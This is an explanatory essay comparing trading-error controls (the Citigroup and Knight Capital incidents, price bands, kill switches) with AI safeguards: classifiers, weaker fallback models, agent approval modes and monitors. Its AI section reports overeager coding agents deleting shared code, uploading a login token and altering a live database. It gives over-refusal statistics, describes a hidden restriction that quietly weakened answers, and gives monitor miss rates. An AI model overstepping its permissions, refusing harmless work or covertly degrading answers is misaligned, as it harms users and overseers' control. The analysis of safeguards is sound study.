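In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London overrode hundreds of soft blocks with one click. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) together describe in unusual detail what each control did.

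On 2 May, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup to handle a large sale of futures on a world share index. Citigroup's trader wanted to offset part of the risk by selling $58 million of European shares. A tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system, but entered 58 million index units instead of $58 million. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

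The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. A data feed had failed and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field read −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

At 08:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft. It showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and gave no figure, because of the same missing market data. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and picked the override without scrolling through the list.

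The hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second pop-up then showed the value of the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Citigroup's electronic trading system refused another seven orders worth $7 billion because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. The other 284, worth $189 billion, went to an algorithm that would sell the shares gradually over the day.

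As the algorithm sold, four automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion, leaving 42 that could continue. At 09:07, the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen should have shown that the desk had a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if prices rose. Instead, it showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, growing rapidly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

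| Control | What it did | Did it depend on someone reading it? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft blocks | Nothing, because the trader overrode them together | Yes |
| Hard blocks | Removed 58 orders worth $248 billion | No |
| Final confirmation | Nothing, because the trader clicked "OK" | Yes |
| Checks on entry to the trading system | Refused 7 orders worth $7 billion | No |
| Gradual selling | Kept most of the remaining shares off the market | No |
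| Automatic suspension | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion | No |
| Alerts to monitoring staff | Nothing before the trader cancelled | Yes |
| Risk screen | Led the trader to find the mistake | Yes |

By the time the order was cancelled, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. In 2024 the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. Both fines included a 30% discount because the firm agreed to settle.

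Citigroup's algorithm was designed to sell gradually to get a better price, not to catch mistakes, but gradual selling may have limited the damage more than any other control. In 14 minutes, the algorithm sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. This was in effect a degraded release, and without it Citigroup could have tried to sell far more before anyone had time to check the order.

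### The missing limit on the whole basket

The hard blocks checked each order in the basket separately. They stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares but had no limit on the basket's total. They blocked 58 orders and let the other 291 continue, even though the same typing error had produced them all. Laboratories avoid this mistake by holding every result from a tube that may contain another patient's blood.

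Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. In 2022 the limit was $4 billion, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket. London had only a soft block on basket value, set at $100 million. Citigroup also had a hard block on orders that were very large compared with a stock's usual daily trading, but it applied to orders sent directly to exchanges and not to those sent through the algorithm. The FCA found that this block would also have stopped the whole basket if it had covered those too.

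Hard blocks can catch many typing errors without stopping real orders, because such errors are often enormous. The $444 billion basket was 111 times the New York limit. But smaller errors can still pass. If the trader had typed one extra zero in the correct field, the basket would have been worth $580 million, and a $4 billion block would have allowed it. A soft block would then have been the main protection, so the design of the pop-up still mattered.

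The pop-up was easy to dismiss, and traders may have got used to dismissing it. The law firm Linklaters suggests in Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* that the screen may have taught traders to click through warnings. The PRA's notice supports this. After an earlier incident in November 2020, a trader said that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. In August that year, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons to override soft blocks. (Doctors also override many alerts, as the section on warnings explains.)

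A better warning would probably have said that the basket was thousands of times larger than usual and asked the trader to type its value. The trader might still have typed the wrong number, but that would have been harder than pressing a button. The second pop-up did show the value, $196 billion, and the trader still clicked "OK", so showing a large number on a familiar screen may not be enough to stop someone from clicking out of habit.

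### Alerts that reached the wrong people, or nobody

Citigroup also had people watching for bad trades as they happened. The team that monitored the firm's own algorithmic orders was short-staffed, with one job vacant for a year. On 2 May its staff were on leave, and at 08:48, eight minutes before the first pop-up, the team handed its work to a desk that normally monitored clients' orders.

Within six seconds of the start of trading, the stand-in desk received 284 alerts, one for each order, because each was worth more than $25 million. The desk didn't pass them on. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and they phoned other desks and checked the news to find the cause. The alerts on their own monitoring system showed that the orders came from a single trader.

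A second team watched for signs of disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about orders suspended for sending too many messages. The team emailed the stand-in desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later. If the algorithm had continued at its average pace until the 09:31 email, Citigroup would have sold about $2 billion more.

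Knight Capital, a US firm that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had an even more expensive failure on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. A setting that started the new software on seven servers started an old, unused program on the eighth.

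The old program had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counting function years earlier and never retested the program. When the market opened, the program kept sending orders even after customers' orders were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

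Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails that reported an error in the order router and named the old program. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC found that connecting them to the firm's monitoring could have prevented the losses.

Once trading began, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight's main monitoring tool didn't show the limit or send alerts when an account exceeded it, lagged when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop orders. Citigroup's automatic suspensions stopped most of its mistaken orders, but Knight had no equivalent control on the faulty router. An automatic check comparing the 212 incoming orders with the millions going out could have stopped the router without waiting for a person to act.

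### Limits that drift

How well an automatic block works depends on its setting, and firms sometimes have good reasons to change it. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, the firm raised the limit from 5% to 15% because markets had become more volatile at the start of the pandemic. In those conditions, a 5% limit might have stopped many sound orders.

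Nobody reviewed the 15% limit for more than two years, until after the accident on 2 May 2022. That day, it suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the total sold. Citigroup restored the 5% limit four days after the accident. An expiry date on the 15% limit would have forced somebody to decide whether the firm still needed it.

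Some of Citigroup's traders could also raise their own limits, and so in effect override them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that quoted prices to clients. They raised it 31 times. A risk committee was supposed to approve every change, but the PRA found that the traders didn't know this.

More recent reviews have found that most firms have the right controls but don't always maintain them well. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate pre-trade checks, and many ran them on an internal server that blocked any order that failed. However, some firms had not clearly assigned responsibility for each control, and some relied on a few staff to investigate a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse. The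 FCA required two of the firms to give formal assurances that they would improve, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

ESMA reviewed the same kind of controls across the EU in 2024, in response to the 2022 crash in Nordic markets. It found that most firms had built them into their trading, but practices varied and were not always robust. In its 2026 guidance, ESMA says trading, risk and compliance staff should set hard limits together. This makes it harder for a trader to loosen a limit to complete one profitable order, though it may also slow changes to limits when markets move quickly.

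### Price bands and trading pauses

Exchanges can't rely on every firm to stop its own mistakes, so they also limit price movements. US regulators began developing the present system after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. At first, exchanges paused trading in individual stocks during extreme price movements. The "limit up, limit down" price bands described earlier replaced those pauses, and the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the bands permanent.

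The centre of each stock's band is the *reference price*, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The band then extends a fixed percentage above and below it:

| Previous closing price | Largest companies and heavily traded funds | Other stocks and funds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

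These percentages come from the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the percentages double for the first group and for the cheaper stocks in the second. The reference price follows the market, so a stock can fall much more than 5% in a day without reaching its band. The band restricts sudden movements, whether or not they result from a mistake.

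Suppose a large company's reference price is $25, so its price band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If a mistaken order pushes the lowest offer down to $23.75, a 15-second countdown starts, during which buyers can take the offer or the seller can cancel it. If neither happens, trading pauses for five minutes, and the stock's main exchange may extend the pause by another five, according to the LULD Plan.

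In the auction that ends the pause, the exchange collects orders without trading them immediately, then looks for the single price at which the most shares can trade. Suppose a seller wants to sell 10,000 shares at any price. Some buyers will pay up to $24 for 6,000 shares in total, and others up to $23 for another 6,000. At $24, only 6,000 shares could trade, but at $23 all 10,000 could, so the price is $23.

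The pause is a fixed five-minute hold, which gives a seller who made a mistake time to notice and withdraw the order. If the price fell because of real bad news, the auction can open at a lower price. According to a 2026 SEC notice, the pauses exist to accommodate such fundamental price moves.

A stock is in a *straddle state* when one side of the market is outside the band and the other is inside it. In the example, the highest bid might be $23.50 and the lowest offer $26. Nobody can sell to the bidder at $23.50, because that price is outside the band. A straddle state doesn't start the 15-second countdown to a pause, and some stocks stay in one for much of the day. There were more than a million straddle states in 2025.

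The bands also apply only during normal trading hours. In 2026 the SEC approved a plan to phase in price bands for overnight trading. The exchanges will first gather data on how prices move at night and then use it to design the later protections, as they explain in their letter proposing the change to the LULD Plan. Daytime bands might cause too many pauses at night, when fewer people trade and one order can move the price further.

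### Do pauses calm prices?

In 2025 prices reached the edge of their bands and started the countdown 97,195 times, and 10,763 pauses followed, so in roughly eight cases out of nine traders filled or cancelled the orders at the edge within 15 seconds. This suggests the short countdown is worth having, since it avoids many longer interruptions. The Operating Committee, made up of exchanges and the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, saw no need to change the bands.

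These counts don't show whether the bands made prices more stable. A price might have recovered just as fast without a band, and some pauses may have only delayed a change that would have happened anyway. A good test would compare similar stocks with and without bands, and check whether prices after the auction lasted or soon reversed.

Pauses could even make prices less stable. If traders expect a pause, they may hurry to sell before it starts and push the price towards the limit. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In 1994, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a theoretical model that halts can increase price swings this way. The effect should be stronger when a halt lasts longer, because traders who don't sell in time have to wait longer to trade.

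China's experience in January 2016 is consistent with this. A new rule paused the whole share market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Share prices might have fallen sharply anyway, so this doesn't prove a magnet effect. But the prospect of closing for the day gave investors a much stronger reason to rush to sell than a five-minute pause does.

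China still limits how far individual shares can move in a day. In July 2026, its exchanges raised the limit from 5% to 10% for shares that carry an official risk warning, partly to improve pricing, according to Caixin's *China Overhauls Stock Trading Rules to Boost Efficiency, Curb Speculation* (2026). If bad news cuts a company's value by 20%, a 5% limit spreads the fall over about five days. Until then, the official price is too high, and sellers may struggle to find buyers.

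The best argument for short pauses is that they give people time to cancel mistaken orders with little disruption to everyone else. But price bands would not have caught all of Citigroup's error. The European index fell by just over 4%, less than even the narrowest US band for stocks above $3. A mistake spread across hundreds of stocks can do a lot of damage without moving most of them far enough to trigger a pause.

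### The kill switch

British and EU rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders if their software goes wrong. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys traces this duty to Article 12 of the technical standards for algorithmic trading.

Knight had no procedure for halting its faulty router. Staff tried to find and repair the problem while the router kept trading. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This started the old program on those servers too and increased the losses. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

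A kill switch is a drastic remedy because it also cancels good orders. Knight's router handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so stopping it would have interrupted many customers' orders. Someone who doesn't yet know the cause may hesitate to shut the system down. A firm can avoid some of this hesitation by deciding in advance how much unexplained trading justifies a shutdown, and letting software trigger it at that level.

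Even a narrower stop can be slow. At 14:27 one day in May 2021, an exchange noticed that Citigroup was sending it about 600 orders a second for one stock. A software fault had switched off the control that should have caught duplicate orders, so the firm's monitoring staff got no alert. Citigroup's technical staff finished cancelling the original order at 14:45, after getting approval from a trading desk. By then the firm had generated nearly 1.1 million orders, about 650,000 of them in those 18 minutes if the rate stayed at 600 a second.

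### Cancelling trades afterwards

A kill switch can't undo completed trades. The firm can trade in the opposite direction, but prices may have moved against it, partly because of its own orders. An exchange can instead cancel trades at clearly wrong prices, but this takes shares or profits away from people who did nothing wrong.

After the 2010 flash crash, US exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash, according to the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Someone who bought shares at 61% below the earlier price lost them, even though a buyer at 59% below kept theirs. The buyer who lost the shares might already have sold them and would then have had to buy replacements at a higher price.

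Exchanges therefore cancel only extreme trades. Knight's error affected 154 stocks, and in 37 of them the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of trading. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, in which prices had moved by at least 30%. Most investors who had traded with Knight could keep their bargains, and those who had paid too much because of its orders usually got no refund.

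### The cost of stopping a good order

Automatic refusal also causes losses when the order is sound. In May 2018, to transfer a holding from another bank, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price. The two orders should have cancelled out, but the exchange rejected both because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order.

Citigroup's staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two, and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, in time for the closing auction. They saw that the matching sale had also been rejected only after the auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The monitoring software listed alerts in order of arrival, without ranking them by size or showing that the two orders belonged together. The exchange's block was reasonable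 for each order considered separately, but the firm needed to hold or release both together.

Blocks can also delay trades that reduce risk. In November 2020, Citigroup was trading a basket for itself when its software applied a price limit meant for clients. The orders went through so slowly that the trader eventually noticed and removed the limit. The firm's loss was small, but a late hedge in a falling market can cost much more.

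If many firms' controls stop trading at once, the whole market suffers too. Algorithmic trading firms supply much of the market's *liquidity*, the ready supply of buyers and sellers that lets others trade without moving the price much. When these firms withdraw, the remaining orders can move prices further and trigger more suspensions. Tight limits are therefore most harmful in volatile markets, when a mistaken order can also do the most damage.

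Firms still accept automatic refusal because executing a mistaken order usually costs far more than delaying a genuine one. Suppose delaying a genuine large order costs $100,000 and executing a mistaken one loses $48 million, as Citigroup's did. Refusing such orders is then cheaper on average if more than about one in 480 is a mistake. The person who placed the order is also usually at a screen and can correct it within minutes. By contrast, a patient may have to give more blood, and a social media user may never learn that a platform has demoted their post.

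If a genuine order exceeds the hard limit, ESMA's guidance doesn't let a colleague approve it as an exception. The firm must first review the limit thoroughly, with risk and compliance staff involved in any change, and the price may move before they finish. Meanwhile, the trader can place a smaller order but can't send the whole refused order in pieces.

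## What do AI services and AI agents do with flagged answers and actions?

AI services answer in seconds, so they can't keep users waiting while a person reads every suspicious request. Like stock exchanges, they let software decide most flagged cases. A person usually gets involved only if a user complains or one account triggers many flags. Flagged cases are harder to handle with AI agents because agents also run commands, delete files and send data.

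Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, published details of their systems in 2026. Most of the figures below are the companies' measurements of their own products.

### Pausing an answer halfway

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of checks. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model checks each response against a list of prohibited kinds of help and blocks any that match.

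For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. If the classifier finds signs that harmful text is coming, the service stops sending words to the user while a separate check runs, then resumes or blocks the answer. The length of this hold doesn't depend on whether a human reviewer is free.

A June 2026 OpenAI help page gives the messages that users of the earlier GPT-5.6 models saw. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users first saw a message that the request "requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time". If the check failed, they saw "This content can't be shown". Some users could retry with a faster but less capable model, and OpenAI promised that this control would never switch models silently. By July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* also covered ChatGPT.

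Flags can also affect a user's other requests. Under the June rules, an account that sent many risky-looking requests could temporarily face extra checks on everything it sent to two of the GPT-5.6 models. New flags extended this period. This is a problem for security researchers because their ordinary work can look like an attacker's.

OpenAI can also deliver answers and investigate the account later. This can reveal an attacker who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking questions, but only after the attacker has the answers. Many companies build OpenAI's models into their own products through its programming interface (API). According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may suspend a company's access to its most cyber-capable models while it reviews suspicious activity. The company can appeal if it needs access back before a seven-day period ends. If the company labels each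 request with a code for the user who sent it, OpenAI may suspend only that user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, one user's behaviour can cut off everyone in the organisation.

### Falling back to a weaker model

Classifiers check every request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, and its successor, Fable 5.1. After most flags, the service runs the same request on a less capable model instead of blocking it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. This *fallback* is Opus 5 for biology and chemistry, and the older Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, after which the flagged text may trigger another fallback.

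The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user can trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. Someone who asks for a summary of a folder of medical papers might lose the stronger model because of one article on viruses.

If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can reword the request or send it to a weaker model. In effect, Anthropic lets users choose between a degraded answer and a hold. This is safe because neither option gives them the stronger model's answer to the flagged request.

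Sending a flagged question to a weaker model makes sense only if that model's answer is useful and safe. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how Anthropic applies this. Opus 5 answers biology questions itself because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 of long research projects that could be dangerous. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so its flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. Anthropic blocks outright any attempt to extract a model's internal reasoning, which could help a competitor copy the model.

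A warning would do little here, because someone planning an attack would ignore a note that the answer is dangerous. A note on a potassium result helps because the doctor wants the right number. Fallback also differs from demoting a social media post, because it gives the same person a less capable answer, while demotion shows the unchanged post to fewer people.

A false positive can cost the user money or leave them without an answer. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before producing any output, including those flagged for biology, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It says its false-positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges. Still, a biologist with a harmless question may pay for the blocked request and again for an answer from a weaker fallback model. Companies that use the API get no fallback unless they set one up. Without one, their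 software receives a code indicating why the model stopped, and their customers may get no answer.

### The restriction that users couldn't see

When Fable 5 launched, one of its restrictions was to deliberately weaken answers to certain requests for help with building advanced language models, without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

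After an outcry from AI researchers, Anthropic told Fortune that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API users would get a reason. The company said "We made the wrong tradeoff" in an apology quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

A hidden restriction of this kind is worse than a hidden demotion on social media. The poster of a demoted video loses viewers, but a researcher who gets a deliberately weak answer may spend days on an experiment based on it. A visible fallback at least lets the researcher check the answer or use another tool.

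### How often do classifiers catch ordinary requests?

Fable 5 initially sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic chose to release it sooner and give biology users worse answers for a while.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. If so, most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. Questions about viruses, poisons and molecule design still trigger fallbacks, so Anthropic doesn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

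In June, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. That figure includes both correct and mistaken flags. It also averages over very different users, since a lawyer might never trigger a fallback and a virologist might trigger one every day.

An outside test of Astra shows the tradeoff more clearly. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent it some requests that it should refuse and some harmless ones:

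| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refused when it should have | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Refused harmless requests | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Astra missed about half as many dangerous requests as the earlier model but refused almost five times as many harmless ones. If one biology request in 1,000 were dangerous, Astra would refuse 83 dangerous requests and about 4,700 harmless ones out of every 100,000, so fewer than 2% of its refusals would be of dangerous requests. It would refuse about 220 more harmless requests than the earlier model for each extra dangerous one it refused. Those extra refusals could be well justified if the dangerous request would help someone make a biological weapon, but could do far more harm than good if it would help with something minor. SecureBio's requests were not a sample of normal traffic, so the rates in everyday use may be quite different.

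### How wrongly flagged users regain access

Both companies suggest that wrongly flagged users reword the request and send feedback. OpenAI advises them to ask for a defensive result and leave out unnecessary details, though it warns that new wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed. Feedback doesn't immediately lift extra checks on an account. Someone whose harmless requests keep getting blocked can contact support with the exact message, the time and a short description of the task.

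People whose work regularly triggers flags can apply for more permissive treatment in advance. Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. To get Blue, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide.

This uses human review efficiently, because OpenAI can vet a security researcher once instead of judging thousands of separate requests. It also makes each vetting mistake more serious, since a dishonest applicant or someone using a stolen account would get more dangerous help. OpenAI has already found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue users, and asked them to reapply.

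Verified users also have to wait for the newest models. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Daybreak Red, and individuals can't apply for Red (OpenAI). Opus 5.5 is not yet part of Anthropic's cyber programme.

### Why an agent's action is different from its text

A wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody uses it, but a command can do damage as soon as it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager agents, which were working on the user's request but went further than the user intended.

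Agents also build on their own earlier steps. If a reviewer rejects the third step after the agent has taken forty more, someone has to find out which of those depended on it and undo them. Stopping for approval at every step avoids this, but an agent that needs 50 approvals at five minutes each would wait more than four hours.

### Approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran most commands. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show that people were careless. But by June 2026, 62% of users had turned on a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of Codex's internal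 users allowed every command that began with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes the whole task in ordinary language, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't started. People also reject plans because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. Still, it suggests that people pay more attention to one important decision than to hundreds of small ones.

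Anthropic tested the prompts with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Human review added very little to the classifier's decisions. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

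The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. A careful developer would probably do better than 13.6%. Also, Anthropic ran the study to evaluate its own product. Even so, the gap is so large that routine prompts are hard to defend as a serious safeguard.

### Letting software approve

In August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default in Claude Code for individual and small-team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, software approves or blocks each action. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked, because developers can review them in version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. A classifier checks the rest, including system commands and anything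 sent to outside services.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower one then reconsiders whatever the quick check flagged. Anthropic measured an earlier version of this system on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
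| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage prevents about 810 unnecessary blocks per 10,000 harmless actions but lets more dangerous ones through. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

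After a block, the agent gets the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue the task. If each block ended the session, long tasks would often fail. With a 0.4% error rate and independent errors, a session with 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent has to ask a person. If it is running where nobody can answer, the software shuts it down. OpenAI similarly advises companies whose agents do sensitive security work to "fail closed", meaning the agent should not go ahead if no reviewer is available.

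OpenAI's Codex relies more on a *sandbox*, an isolated space that limits what the agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with no network access, can typically change files only in the current workspace, and needs approval to go outside these limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature in which a separate agent, instead of the user, reviews those requests. With this feature, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often, and the reviewing agent approves around 99% of what it checks (OpenAI). That is higher than the 97% approval rate of Claude Code's users, which shows that an approval rate is poor evidence of the quality of review.

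Evidence from real use also favours automatic approval, but it is weaker than that from the controlled test. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model did the grading. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

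OpenAI adds a monitor that follows Astra's reasoning and actions while the agent works. The monitor can pause or end a task, but it doesn't check each action before it happens, so some harm may occur first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through the API stops, so a company may lose a night's work if this happens overnight.

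### Letting work continue before approval

An agent can also finish its work in a form that doesn't take effect until a reviewer approves it. Programmers have long done this with *pull requests*, proposed changes that other people can examine before adding them to the main code. The vehicle-automation company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and their pull requests are ready for review by morning. The agent can take hundreds of steps that depend on earlier ones, and the reviewer makes one decision about the result. If the reviewer rejects it, the main code stays as it was.

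A sandbox gives similar protection while the agent is working, but some tasks, such as sending an email the agent has written, require access outside it. The software then needs a rule for what may leave the sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode never approves sending secrets or private code to an outside destination. Users who want to send them must leave auto mode or run the command themselves, so this works much like a trading firm's hard block, except that the user can switch it off.

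Undo is useful when the system has kept the earlier state and nobody has acted on the change. Version control can restore old code, but not work that the developer never saved to it. Claude Code's classifier therefore checks for unsaved changes before it allows a command that could erase them. Undo can't reverse a leak, because deleting a published password doesn't remove copies other people have made.

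In a *staged rollout*, a change goes to a small group first and reaches everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this with Astra inside the company, restricting its use for an initial period before more staff could use it as a coding agent. Like reducing the reach of a post, this limits how many people a mistake affects. It works well for a bug that slows down a website, since engineers can spot the problem and reverse the change, but badly for one that exposes medical records, because even the first small group of patients may suffer lasting harm.

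### More code and more security flaws than people can check

Drafts reduce the number of decisions, but someone still has to review the finished work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may not have caused all of this increase, because the most active developers may have adopted it first. But if a team's reviewers were already busy 80% of the time, 25% more work of the same kind would take them to 100%, and the backlog would no longer stabilize. Faster agents therefore help such a team only if review gets faster too.

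AI also adds to the work of security teams. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, though none were against a fully hardened target. Somebody has to confirm each new flaw, write and test a fix, and get users to install it.

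Publishing a report of a security flaw early can help attackers, but holding it leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. After its own tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches, and sent the findings to the people who maintain the affected software. It is not telling the public the product names or how the exploits work, because some systems may still be unpatched. In this form of reduced release, the maintainers get the details and the public gets a summary.

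OpenAI's Codex Security, a tool that searches code for flaws, tries to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated environment before showing it to the user (OpenAI). It then proposes a patch that the user can turn into a pull request, but doesn't change the code automatically.

Suppose such a tool suspects 200 flaws, of which 30 are real. If it reproduces 24 of the real ones and wrongly confirms 4 that aren't real, the developers have 28 reports to read instead of 200, and 86% of them are right. However, nobody sees the other 6 real flaws, some of which may appear only under the settings of a live system. The developers could keep the unconfirmed findings in a separate list and check a sample when they have time. They still have to judge whether each confirmed flaw matters and whether the patch breaks something else.

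The people who receive such reports may not be able to run the same test, because a program that demonstrates a flaw can also help an attacker. In an example from OpenAI, a defender asked GPT-5.5 for a program to check that a fix for a published flaw worked, and the standard version responded that the chat "was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk". In OpenAI's later tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such programs under ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. A volunteer who maintains free software and has no trusted access may therefore be unable to check an AI-written flaw report with the model that wrote it.

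## Do warnings on unreviewed outputs protect the people who receive them?

Releasing an output with a warning makes sense only if the warning helps the recipient. A warning can make recipients less sure that the output is right. It can also change what they do, so that a doctor cancels a prescription or a user decides not to share a post. It can also shift responsibility to recipients, who will find it harder to blame the sender if they go ahead and something goes wrong. This shift can happen even if the warning doesn't change what they believe or do. Citigroup's pop-up, for example, didn't stop the trader, but it made the trader responsible for approving the order.

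### Labels on posts and headlines

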